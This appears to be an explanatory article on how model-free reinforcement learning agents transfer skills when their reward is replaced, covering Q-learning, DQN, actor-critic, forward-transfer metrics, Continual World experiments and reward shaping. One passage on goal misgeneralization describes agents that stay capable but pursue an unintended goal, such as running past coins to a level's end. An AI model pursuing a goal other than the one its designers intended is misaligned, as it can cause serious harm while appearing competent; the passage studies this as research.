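# Transfer of skills learned under one reward to a new reward in model-free agents

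## What it means to give a trained agent a new reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer chooses it to represent the task, such as points in a video game or the forward speed of a walking robot. To study transfer to a new reward, an experimenter takes an agent that has learned from one reward (the source reward), replaces that reward with another (the target reward), and lets the agent continue learning. For example, a robot that has learned to walk forward might now receive reward for walking backward. Its earlier training could help it learn this much faster than an untrained robot, make no difference, or hinder it.

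Which of these happens depends on what the trained agent contains, and that depends on how it learned.

### A maze with four boxes

The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

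A small maze from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a good running example. A rat starts at a junction, S1, where turning left takes it to a second junction, S2, and turning right takes it to a third, S3. Its next turn takes it to one of four boxes. The boxes to the left and right of S2 hold rewards of 0 and 4, and those to the left and right of S3 hold 2 and 3. The junctions are the states, the turns are the actions, and the rat gets no reward until it reaches a box.

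A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Sutton and Barto leave discounting out of the maze. With γ = 0.9, going left and then right gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

A value function is the return an agent can expect on average. There is one version for states and one for actions:

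vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The value of an action depends on the policy π that the rat follows afterwards. If the rat flips a coin at every junction, S2 is worth 2 (the average of 0 and 4) and S3 is worth 2.5, so turning right at S1 is better than turning left, at 2.25 against 1.8. A rat that chooses well at the second junction should turn left at S1 instead, as the values under best play show.

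| Turn | Leads to | Reward now | Value under best play (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, left | S2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| S1, right | S3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| S2, left | box | 0 | 0 |
| S2, right | box | 4 | 4 |
| S3, left | box | 2 | 2 |
| S3, right | box | 3 | 3 |

These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best action available next. Most of the learning algorithms below adjust their estimates to satisfy this equation.

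### How the agent learns

Q-learning starts with a guess Q(s, a) for every entry in the last column and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)]

Here S′ is the state the agent has just reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the step size α sets how large each correction is. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, so that it keeps trying actions whose current estimates are low.

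A table works for three junctions. It does not work for a video game, where the state is a screen full of pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Three hidden layers process them, and the output layer gives one estimated value for each possible action. (Researchers often call the hidden layers the body and the output layer the head.) Training adjusts the weights θ to shrink the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

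L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ′) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

where θ′ is an earlier copy of the weights. The network is therefore chasing a target that it partly computes itself. In ordinary supervised learning the correct answers stay put.

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order learns poorly. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with a replay buffer, a store of past steps in the form (state, action, reward, next state). Their buffer held the latest million frames, and each update used 32 steps drawn from it at random. They give three reasons for using one: each step can serve in many updates, random draws break up the correlation between neighbouring steps, and mixing old and new behaviour dampens feedback loops in which a change of policy changes the data, which changes the policy again. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a version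 that draws some steps more often than others, which beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

Each step stored in the replay buffer includes a reward, which is wrong once the experimenter switches the agent to a new reward. If the experimenter leaves the buffer as it is, the agent keeps training on the source reward until new experience replaces the old steps. But if only the reward has changed, the rest of each record is still correct, so an experimenter who can compute the target reward for a stored step could relabel it and keep the data.

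The other large family of methods, actor-critic, splits the work between two learners. The actor is the policy itself, with weights θ. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, with weights w, and its errors train the actor. In the simplest version in Sutton and Barto's textbook the agent takes a step and computes how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted:

δ = R + γ v(S′, w) − v(S, w)

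Both learners then use δ. The critic moves its estimate for S in the direction of the error, and the actor makes the action it has just taken more likely if δ was positive and less likely if it was negative:

w ← w + α δ ∇v(S, w)

θ ← θ + β δ ∇ln π(A | S, θ)

with α and β as the two step sizes. (For discounted episodes the full algorithm also shrinks the actor's update as the episode goes on.) If the box right of S2 suddenly pays 1 where the critic predicted 4, δ is −3. The critic marks S2 down and the actor becomes less inclined to turn right there.

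Many actor-critic methods are on-policy, meaning that they need fresh experience from the current policy for every update. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents an off-policy method that can learn from past experience stored in a replay buffer. The method adds a bonus to each reward for the randomness (entropy) of the policy, and a temperature setting controls the size of the bonus. The actor then moves towards a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value. If several actions have equally high estimated values, this policy keeps trying all of them, whereas an agent that maximizes reward alone may settle on one.

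### What "model-free" leaves out

All of these methods are model-free, meaning that they learn from sampled experience without building a model of the environment that they could use to predict the consequences of an action. In the maze, a model-based agent would learn where each turn leads and, separately, how much reward each box gives. It would then choose its route by simulating the possible paths, which is called planning.

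Sutton and Barto use a change of reward in a rat's maze to show how model-based and model-free agents differ. The reward in the box to the right of S2 drops from 4 to 1, and the experimenter puts the rat directly into that box so it learns of the change. A planner updates that one number in its reward model, searches again and turns right twice for a reward of 3, without running the maze again.

The Q-learner has to run the maze. Take α = 0.5, the values in the table above, and a rat that always follows its highest estimate. On the first run it goes left and right as usual, gets 1, and lowers its estimate for the final turn from 4 to 2.5. Its estimate for turning left at S1 is still 3.6, because that update came before it reached the box. The second run brings this down to 2.925 and the third to 2.25, which is at last below the 2.7 for turning right. On the fourth run it turns right. That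 is a mild case, too. If the box left of S3 had gone up from 2 to 10, this rat would never have learned of it, since nothing in its estimates would send it there. (A planner would also have to discover the new payment somehow. What planning saves is the slow passing back of the news from the box to the first junction.)

Psychologists have run much the same test on rats, changing only the reward. In a 1981 experiment that Sutton and Barto describe, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected one group with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever was returned, no longer connected to the pellets, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the first trials, although they had never fallen ill after pressing it. In 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Once the pellets had been made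 unappealing, rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, while rats trained with 500 pressed about as often as before. The widely accepted interpretation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats with less training were planning with a model, while those with more had formed a habit, the animal counterpart of a model-free policy.

A model-free agent may still have learned something useful for a new reward. "Model-free" describes the learning algorithm and doesn't specify what the layers of a trained network represent. A DQN that plays a game like Pong well must extract the ball's position from the pixels, and that information is useful under many different rewards.

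### Reward, dynamics, observations

Papers on transfer use "new task" to mean several different things. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier work partly by what the old and new tasks share. This section distinguishes three kinds of change.

Changing the reward doesn't change the states or the effects of actions. For example, if a box in a maze now gives a reward of 1, every corridor still leads where it did before.

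A change of dynamics alters what happens after an action. In the Atari game Space Invaders, the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their bombs. A built-in variant makes the bombs fall faster. The player still scores points by shooting aliens, but the old timing for dodging no longer works.

A change of observations alters what the agent sees but leaves the underlying game the same. Another Space Invaders variant makes the aliens invisible except for a brief flash whenever the player hits one. The aliens' positions are unaffected, but a network that relied on seeing them now has little information about where they are.

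Real variants often change both the reward and the physics. Rusu and colleagues classify the "Breakthru" version of Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, as a change in how points accumulate, but the ball also breaks through bricks instead of bouncing off them. An agent that does badly there may have trouble with the scoring or with the physics, and its score alone is not enough to tell which. Changing only the reward is the cleanest test, but Rusu and colleagues point out that even a difference confined to a few states can shift values everywhere, because each value sums rewards along whole paths. In the maze, altering one box changed the value of a turn two steps earlier.

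### Competence and the goal it served

Suppose a robot rat runs the maze from camera images, controlling its own legs. To reach the box with a reward of 4, it has to learn to recognize junctions, walk without hitting walls, and turn. These abilities are equally useful for reaching any other box. If the network holds them in a form that training on the target reward can reuse, the agent has general competence, and the training only has to redirect it. But the network might have learned something narrower, such as a direct link from the look of the first junction to the leg movements of a left turn. This is a goal-specific skill, meaning one that can't be redirected by a new reward unless the agent relearns most of it.

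The outcome of training on a new reward does not show whether the agent's earlier skills were goal-specific or reusable. An agent that learns the new reward slowly may have had only goal-specific skills, or it may have had reusable ones that the training procedure destroyed or failed to use. The second case is an optimization problem, which calls for a better way of continuing the training. How to measure transfer and distinguish between these explanations is a separate subject.

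The same distinction between competence and goal appears in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent, in an environment unlike its training environment, earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. In their best-known example, an agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level ran there past coins placed elsewhere, even though the reward for the coin had not changed. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path: its probability under a policy that pursues a reward, averaged over possible rewards, and its probability under a fixed policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward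 is low and the first probability is, on average, higher. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. This is a stronger claim, because an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place may not be able to reach the right one.

Alignment researchers distinguish failures of competence from failures of goal because they carry different dangers. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that loses its competence in a new setting can cause accidents, whereas one that keeps its competence but pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Making an agent more competent does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with a faulty reward model, where a better transition model only makes the planner more effective at pursuing the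 wrong thing. It is easy to identify which part of a planner holds the competence and which holds the goal. A model-free agent has no such parts, and Langosco and colleagues say only that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward. The idea of goal misgeneralization still presupposes that the two are partly separable, and replacing an agent's reward is a direct way to test how separable they are.

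## How transfer is measured and what each explanation of failure predicts

To measure what an agent has kept from training on the source reward, researchers compare it with a scratch baseline, which is the same algorithm trained on the target reward from random initial weights. The agent shows negative transfer if its earlier training makes it learn the target reward more slowly or less well than this baseline. Researchers can disagree about whether an agent shows negative transfer if they compare different parts of its training or use different baselines.

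### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots an agent's performance on the target reward against how much it has trained on that reward. The curve's starting height shows performance before any such training, which is called zero-shot transfer or jumpstart. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) adds an evaluation before training begins to measure it.

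Low initial performance can be a misleading measure of transfer. In the maze example, after the reward in the best box drops from 4 to 1, the trained rat gets 1 on its first run, while an untrained rat that flips a coin at each junction averages 1.5. The trained rat's zero-shot performance is worse than random, but on its fourth run it gets 3, the highest reward now available. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, make the general objection that a jumpstart measures only what happens before learning.

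Another option is to compare the two agents after a fixed budget of training, which *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls performance at fixed time. The result depends on the budget, because a short one favours whichever agent started higher and a long one may let both reach the same level. A comparison at the end of training also misses any loss the agent has since recovered from, as *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) points out. One could instead measure how long each agent takes to reach a threshold, but Taylor and Stone note that the benefit then depends on the threshold, which may be arbitrary.

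### Forward transfer

Forward transfer takes the whole curve into account. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns one task after another, define it as

FT = (AUC − AUC_scratch) / (1 − AUC_scratch)

where AUC, the area under the learning curve, is the agent's average success rate over the training budget. It lies between 0 and 1. An agent that learns exactly as fast as the scratch baseline scores 0, and one that succeeds every time from the first step scores 1.

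Suppose the scratch baseline has an area of 0.6. A pretrained agent with an area of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = +0.5, and one with an area of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 0.6) / 0.4 = −1.0.

With a scratch area of 0.6, a gain of 0.2 scores +0.5 and a loss of 0.2 scores −0.5, but the range of possible scores is lopsided. The agent can gain at most 0.4, which the formula scales to +1, while it can lose up to 0.6, which gives −1.5. The lowest possible score is −9 with a scratch area of 0.9 and −99 with 0.99, but only −0.25 on a hard task with a scratch area of 0.2. Easy tasks can therefore dominate an average.

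In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on a task where the robot arm presses a handle from the side. The agent averaged a success rate of 0.95 over training but had a forward transfer of −4.67, while a rival method that averaged 0.99 had +0.93. They exclude runs where the scratch area is within 0.001 of 1, but scores like this can still occur. A strongly negative score may mean only that the baseline was nearly perfect, so it makes sense to read it alongside the areas, which Nath and colleagues also report.

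Learning curves with different shapes can also have the same area under them. A pretrained agent that starts at a success rate of 0.6 and never improves has an area of 0.6, and an agent trained from scratch that goes from 0 to 1 might have the same area. Forward transfer is then 0, although the pretrained agent started far ahead and learned nothing. Only the zero-shot and end-of-budget success rates show the difference.

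The formula needs a performance measure with a known ceiling, such as a success rate. Raw reward has none, and a ratio of areas based on it can change even when the agents' behavior doesn't. In an example from Taylor and Stone, the area is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, so the ratio (the difference divided by the area without transfer) is 1.0. Adding a constant to the reward that raises both areas by 500 lowers the ratio to 0.5. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses raw returns and replaces the 1 in the formula with the largest area among the curves, so its values depend on which methods it compares.

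Other papers define forward transfer differently. *ACCRUE* (2026) uses the average success rate during training on a new task, without subtracting the learning curve of an agent trained from scratch. An agent could score 0.7 on that measure and still have learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats comparing the area under the learning curve with that of a single-task baseline as the standard meaning, and warns against confusing it with variants.

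### What the scratch baseline has to match

Suppose an agent trains on a source reward for 1 million steps and then needs 400,000 more to reach a good level on the target reward, while an agent trained from scratch on the target reward needs 1 million. Transfer takes 600,000 fewer steps if we count only training on the target task, but 400,000 more if we also count training on the source reward.

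Taylor and Stone consider both comparisons legitimate, but for different purposes. If someone trains an agent on an easier task only to prepare it for a harder one, the total training time matters. If the agent already exists, only the training on the new task matters. They found that most transfer methods of the time ignored the time spent on the source task. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call the comparison weak transfer when it leaves out source training and strong transfer when it includes it. To measure strong transfer, one can shift the pretrained agent's learning curve to the right by the length of its source training. Reusing the source training also changes the comparison. If five target rewards share the same source training in the example above, the total is 3 million steps, against 5 million from scratch.

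Comparing agents with and without earlier training, given the same amount of target-task data, shows whether that training left anything useful for the new task, regardless of how much data or compute that training used.

The baseline must also match in everything except the earlier training. Wołczyk and colleagues provide a check on this because they report forward transfer even for the first task in a sequence, when there is nothing to transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.13 on that task. PackNet, a method that reserves part of the network for each task, scored −0.49, and a version that replays all past experience scored +0.43. The replay version trained on batches of 512 stored steps, while the standard agent used 128, which probably explains much of its lead. These scores come from differences between algorithms and between sets of runs, not from transfer, so a modest score on a single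 task deserves caution.

### Three explanations for failed transfer

Even with a good baseline, negative transfer has at least three possible explanations. The agent's skills may be goal-specific. They may instead be reusable but lost or left unused in training, which is an optimization difficulty. Or they may have been too narrow to begin with, failing in slightly unfamiliar situations even when the reward is the same.

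A narrow skill is easy to mistake for a goal-specific one. A new reward often sends the agent to places it rarely visited before. If it performs poorly there, its skills may seem specific to the old goal, even though it would have performed poorly there under the old reward too. This worry is realistic. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that small changes to an agent's visual input can substantially degrade a learned policy.

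The explanations lead to different expectations if the experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Test | Goal-specific skill | Optimization difficulty | Skill too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward, same environment, training restarted | No loss | Loss is possible | No loss |
| Same reward, new layouts or appearance | Performs well | Performs well until training resumes | Performs badly from the start |
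| New reward, same environment | Learns slowly | Learns slowly | Learns slowly where the new reward leads to unfamiliar states |
| New reward, with a remedy that adds no information about it | Little improvement | Can beat the scratch baseline | Little improvement |

The last row covers changes to the training procedure that give the agent no information about the new task. Examples are replaying states from the source task so that the network keeps its old responses to them, and resetting one layer to random weights. If such a change makes the agent learn much faster than the scratch baseline, the advantage must come from something the agent already had.

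A reset may bring a struggling agent back up to the scratch baseline simply by clearing away weights that were in the way, which shows an obstruction but not reusable competence. Success is good evidence of reusable competence only if the agent does better than the baseline, and the baseline should get the same remedy in case resets help everyone. A failed remedy is little evidence about whether the competence was there, because the remedy itself can do harm. In *Continual World*, the agent that kept and replayed all its past experience had an average forward transfer of −1.34 over 20 tasks, against +0.20 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that replay constrained the critic too much, since it had to go on fitting old tasks along with the new one.

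"Optimization difficulty" is a broad label. Meinert and colleagues distinguish catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages useful abilities, from loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning gradually reduces the ability to learn at all. Replay addresses forgetting by protecting old abilities, and a reset addresses loss of plasticity by restoring the capacity to learn new ones.

### From a task to the same task

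Wołczyk and colleagues ran the test in the first row of the table, which doesn't require a new reward. They trained a soft actor-critic agent on every ordered pair of ten robot-arm tasks, such as hammering, pushing an object and closing a window, with 1 million steps for each task. In 90 of the 100 pairs, the tasks differ in their objects as well as their rewards, so these pairs can't isolate the effect of changing the reward. In the other ten, the agent trains on the same task twice.

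Forward transfer for those ten agents averaged 0.38, although one would expect agents to carry on where they left off and score close to 1 on any task they had mastered. The average for the 90 pairs of different tasks works out at about 0.27, so training first on the same task added only about 0.1 compared with training first on another. Agents that had trained on pushing an object past a wall relearned that task no faster than from scratch (−0.05), whereas agents first trained on pulling a stick scored 0.21 on it.

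The goal was the same in both halves of training, so a skill tied to that goal should have served perfectly well. A narrow skill should have too, because the situations were the same. That leaves the procedure. Wołczyk and colleagues suspected three features of it that make sense when the task changes and are needless when it doesn't:

- The agent gets a new output head for each task, with random weights.
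- The experimenter empties the replay buffer at the switch.
- For the first 10,000 steps the agent acts at random in order to explore.

They tested these by removing them from the procedure. The table gives forward transfer for four of the tasks and the average for all ten.

| Task | Standard procedure | One shared head | One shared head, buffer kept | One shared head, no random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
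| Push | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Push past a wall | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Press a handle from the side | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unplug a peg | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average of all ten | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The new head made no difference on average. The other two features were harmful, and Wołczyk and colleagues conjecture that the harm comes from their combination. Updates begin after 1,000 steps, with one update per step, so the networks are updated roughly 9,000 times using only data from random actions. These data are very different from the skilled behaviour the networks had learned from, and soft actor-critic handles the shift poorly.

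Letting the trained policy act from the first step is the more informative of the two successful changes. Keeping the buffer gives the agent more data than the scratch baseline as well as better weights, because the buffer holds experience from the target task with correct rewards. Letting the trained policy act supplies no stored data, so everything useful in those early steps comes from what the network already contains. The rise from 0.38 to 0.61 is therefore better evidence that the agent already had the competence and the standard procedure was wasting it. Part of the remaining gap may exist because an agent that never fully mastered a task can't score 1. None of the four settings combined both changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss they explain together.

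A harsher test in the same benchmark runs through the ten tasks twice. With one method for protecting old skills, forgetting averaged 0.02, so the agent could still perform most of the earlier tasks with their original heads. When the tasks were repeated with new heads, forward transfer averaged 0.40 lower than on the first pass. Here too the agent had the relevant skills, but training failed to use them.

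When an experiment does change the reward, the same-task result is a second reference point. A score of 0.3 on a new reward looks poor against an ideal of 1, but less so if the same procedure scores 0.38 when nothing has changed.

### Which reward taught the skill

Good transfer also needs careful interpretation. In a follow-up, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) again trained agents on pairs of tasks, and used the policy from the earlier task for initial exploration on the later one. For agents that also kept their actor and critic, this raised average forward transfer on pairs of different tasks from 0.25 to 0.32. One possible explanation is that the agents had learned something general about moving the arm, independent of any particular reward.

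Meinert and colleagues argue that the experiment doesn't establish this. Their survey lists ten properties that a continually learning agent should have, including reward-independent learning, which means acquiring knowledge or skills without relying on the task reward that later makes them useful. The agent may receive other rewards in the meantime, as long as they didn't help teach the skill that transferred. In this experiment, the old policies came from earlier task rewards, and the tasks overlap. Many of the robot-arm tasks reward the agent for reaching or grasping an object, so an agent that reaches well on a new task may be reusing a skill it learned for a goal the two tasks share.

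Rapid learning after a reward appears doesn't establish transfer, because the agent may simply be good at learning from rewards. Meinert and colleagues use Edward Tolman's maze experiments to illustrate better evidence. Rats that had explored a maze without food improved abruptly once food was introduced, and quickly approached the performance of rats that had received food from the start. Their earlier behavior had not shown what they knew, and Tolman could infer it only by comparing them with a control group. A similar test of an artificial agent needs a matched control that lacks the relevant earlier experience, and a record of which rewards were active while the agent acquired the skill.

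## What a learned value function keeps from the old reward

A table of Q-values is the easiest place to see what survives a change of reward, because the table is all the agent has learned. Once training has finished, every entry satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here p is the transition function, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Changing the reward doesn't change p, but the agent stores only the total on the left, so it can't replace the old reward with the new one.

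### A corridor with its reward moved

In a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4, an agent moves one state left or right at each step, and a run ends when it enters state 0 or state 4. The source reward is 1 for entering state 4 and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, states 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under the optimal policy. The experimenter then moves the reward to state 0, which reverses these values to 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

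| State and move | Value under source reward | Value under target reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 1 |
| 1, right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2, left | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 2, right | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3, left | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3, right | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six entries are now wrong, but at first Q-learning can correct only the two at the ends, where the reward itself changed. For example, moving right from state 2 still gives no reward and still leads to a state with a stored value of 1, so the update leaves that entry at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

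Suppose the agent starts each run in state 2, always takes the move with the higher value, and learns with a step size of 0.5. These are its first ten steps after the switch.

| Step | Move | Entry updated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 2, right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 to 4, run ends | 3, right | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2, right | 0.9 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 3 to 2 | 3, left | 0.81 | 0.772 |
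| 5 | 2 to 3 | 2, right | 0.815 | 0.754 |
| 6 | 3 to 2 | 3, left | 0.772 | 0.725 |
| 7 | 2 to 3 | 2, right | 0.754 | 0.704 |
| 8 | 3 to 2 | 3, left | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| 9 | 2 to 1 | 2, left | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 1 to 2 | 1, right | 0.81 | 0.733 |

After receiving less reward than it predicted at state 4 once, the agent moves back and forth between states 2 and 3. On step 9 it reaches state 1, next to the new reward, but on step 10 it turns around because its stored value for moving left from state 1 is 0.

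Without random exploration, this agent will never find the reward, because its old values shrink but stay above zero, while the value of moving left from state 1 is exactly zero. With exploration, it will eventually reach state 0, but one success may not change its behavior. If the success comes right after step 10, it raises the value of moving left to 0.5, still below the 0.733 for moving right. The update for state 2 uses only the highest value at state 1, so the new reward can't affect the values of other states until the agent succeeds again or the value of moving right from state 1 falls below 0.5.

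The scratch baseline starts with a table of zeros and picks at random between equal values. Half of its first runs end in state 0, and a single success makes it prefer moving left from state 1. So the source training has caused negative transfer. Resetting the trained table to zero would only bring the agent up to the scratch baseline, because the table held nothing useful for the new reward.

### When the old policy is still the best one

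Some changes of reward leave the best policy as it was. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified another, potential-based shaping. The experimenter assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every step from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run these additions cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. If the final state has a potential of 0, the discounted total of the additions is −Φ(s) for every route from s, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

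Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change can make the old policy suboptimal. In a particular environment, some other changes may still leave it optimal. For example, if the corridor still gives a reward of 1 at state 4, adding a reward of up to 0.81 at state 0 keeps moving right the best choice in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

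An agent that keeps learning can do worse for a while even if it starts with an optimal policy for the new reward. Suppose the experimenter halves the reward at state 4. Moving right is still optimal, but the first run lowers the value of moving right in state 3 from 1 to 0.75, which is below the 0.81 for moving left. On its next run, the agent therefore turns back from state 3 twice before finishing. Doubling the reward has no such effect.

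For changes of reward in general, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much return the agent loses by keeping its old optimal policy instead of switching to the new one:

loss ≤ 2 max|r − r′| / (1 − γ)

where r and r′ are the old and new rewards and the maximum is over all states and actions. The proof has two halves. Let δ be the largest difference between the rewards and Δ the largest difference between their optimal values. One step of the Bellman equation adds at most δ and discounts whatever difference lies ahead, so Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ). The same argument shows that the old policy's own value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ) when the reward changes. Adding the two gives the bound.

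In the corridor, δ is 1 and the bound is 20, although no run can have a return above 1. The bound is informative only when the rewards are close. A large difference between the rewards doesn't imply a large loss, since multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the old policy optimal. The bound limits only the loss from keeping the old policy, which is not directly related to how quickly the agent would learn a better one.

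### Old values as a leftover reward

An agent that starts on a new reward with the Q-table it learned under the old reward is a Q-learner with unusual initial values. Wiewiora analyzed the effect of such values in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003) by comparing two learners. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards with potential Φ. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

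The proof compares the two learners' errors at each update. Both errors contain γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), in the shaped learner because the experimenter added it to the reward, and in the other because the two terms are part of its estimates for s′ and s. Their tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values, as ε-greedy does, gives both learners the same probabilities for their next action.

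This applies directly to transfer, because an old Q-table is the sum of the old state values and the old preferences between actions. Keeping the table is therefore equivalent to keeping only the preferences and receiving shaping rewards with the old state values as the potential. These shaping rewards penalize the agent for moving away from the old reward's location. In the corridor, the agent behaves as if it received a penalty of 0.171 for moving left from state 2, a penalty of 0.19 for moving left from state 3, and a net reward of 0.19 instead of 1 for entering state 0.

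Because the penalty is potential-based, it can't change which policy is optimal. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) relies on a similar fact for an agent that repeatedly revises its hypothesis about what causes rewards and copies its old Q-values into each new version. Under the paper's conditions, a tabular learner converges to the optimal values from any starting table. The starting values still affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent must find a goal, in which initial values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep the growth polynomial in deterministic environments. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that on a 25-by-25 grid, whether shaping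 helps depends on the initial Q-values, even when the optimal values are used as the potential.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict" because the two learners must see the same samples. This seems too harsh for tabular learners, since two learners that choose actions with the same probabilities will also generate the same experiences with the same probabilities. The more serious limitation is that the proof covers only tabular learners.

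### From tables to networks

Wiewiora's proof assumes that each update changes one table entry by a fixed fraction of the error. A neural network's update multiplies the error by a gradient, which depends on the current weights. A network trained on the source reward and a fresh network that receives shaping rewards have different weights, so the same error changes their estimates differently. The equivalence would still hold if the experimenter froze the old state values and added them to a new network's output, because the frozen part has no gradient. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights that hold the old values. Wiewiora left continuous states and restricted representations to future research.

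An update to a network also changes its estimates for states the agent isn't visiting. Correcting the value of state 3 might lower the value of state 1, which could speed up the unlearning or erase something useful. But the network's hidden layers may also contain features that help with any reward, which a table lacks. One can't tell from the corridor which effect will be larger.

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often two different rewards give a critic conflicting gradients. On eight tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, they computed the critic's gradient on the same stored steps under each reward and counted the two gradients as conflicting if their dot product was negative. For critics trained on a single reward, the gradients conflicted 51% of the time, compared with 9% for two batches with the same reward. Unrelated directions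 would conflict about half the time, so a different reward gave these critics a roughly unrelated gradient.

They also trained critics on many rewards at once. Their agent acts to earn one reward but stores that reward's components, such as speed and the penalty for movement, so that it can calculate what each step would have earned under other rewards. The critic receives the reward's specification as an extra input. Conflict between rewards fell to 7%. So a single network can learn several rewards with little interference, and the conflict in the ordinary critics came at least partly from how they were trained. But these critics had trained on the rewards being compared, so the result doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

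A learned value function depends on a policy as well as a reward. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) examines why pretraining a critic on stored data gives no advantage in later fine-tuning. The pretrained critic estimates the value of each action assuming the agent then follows the original policy, but fine-tuning changes that policy. A new reward adds to this problem. *Experience-Efficient Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Pre-Training* (2025) keeps the pretrained policy network and discards the value network, on the grounds that a policy learns physics that similar environments share, while reward definitions differ too much to transfer.

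### Keeping the reward separate

Barreto and colleagues avoid the problem by storing the value in two parts. They describe each step by a vector of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. The value of an action under policy π is then

Qπ(s, a) = ψπ(s, a) · w

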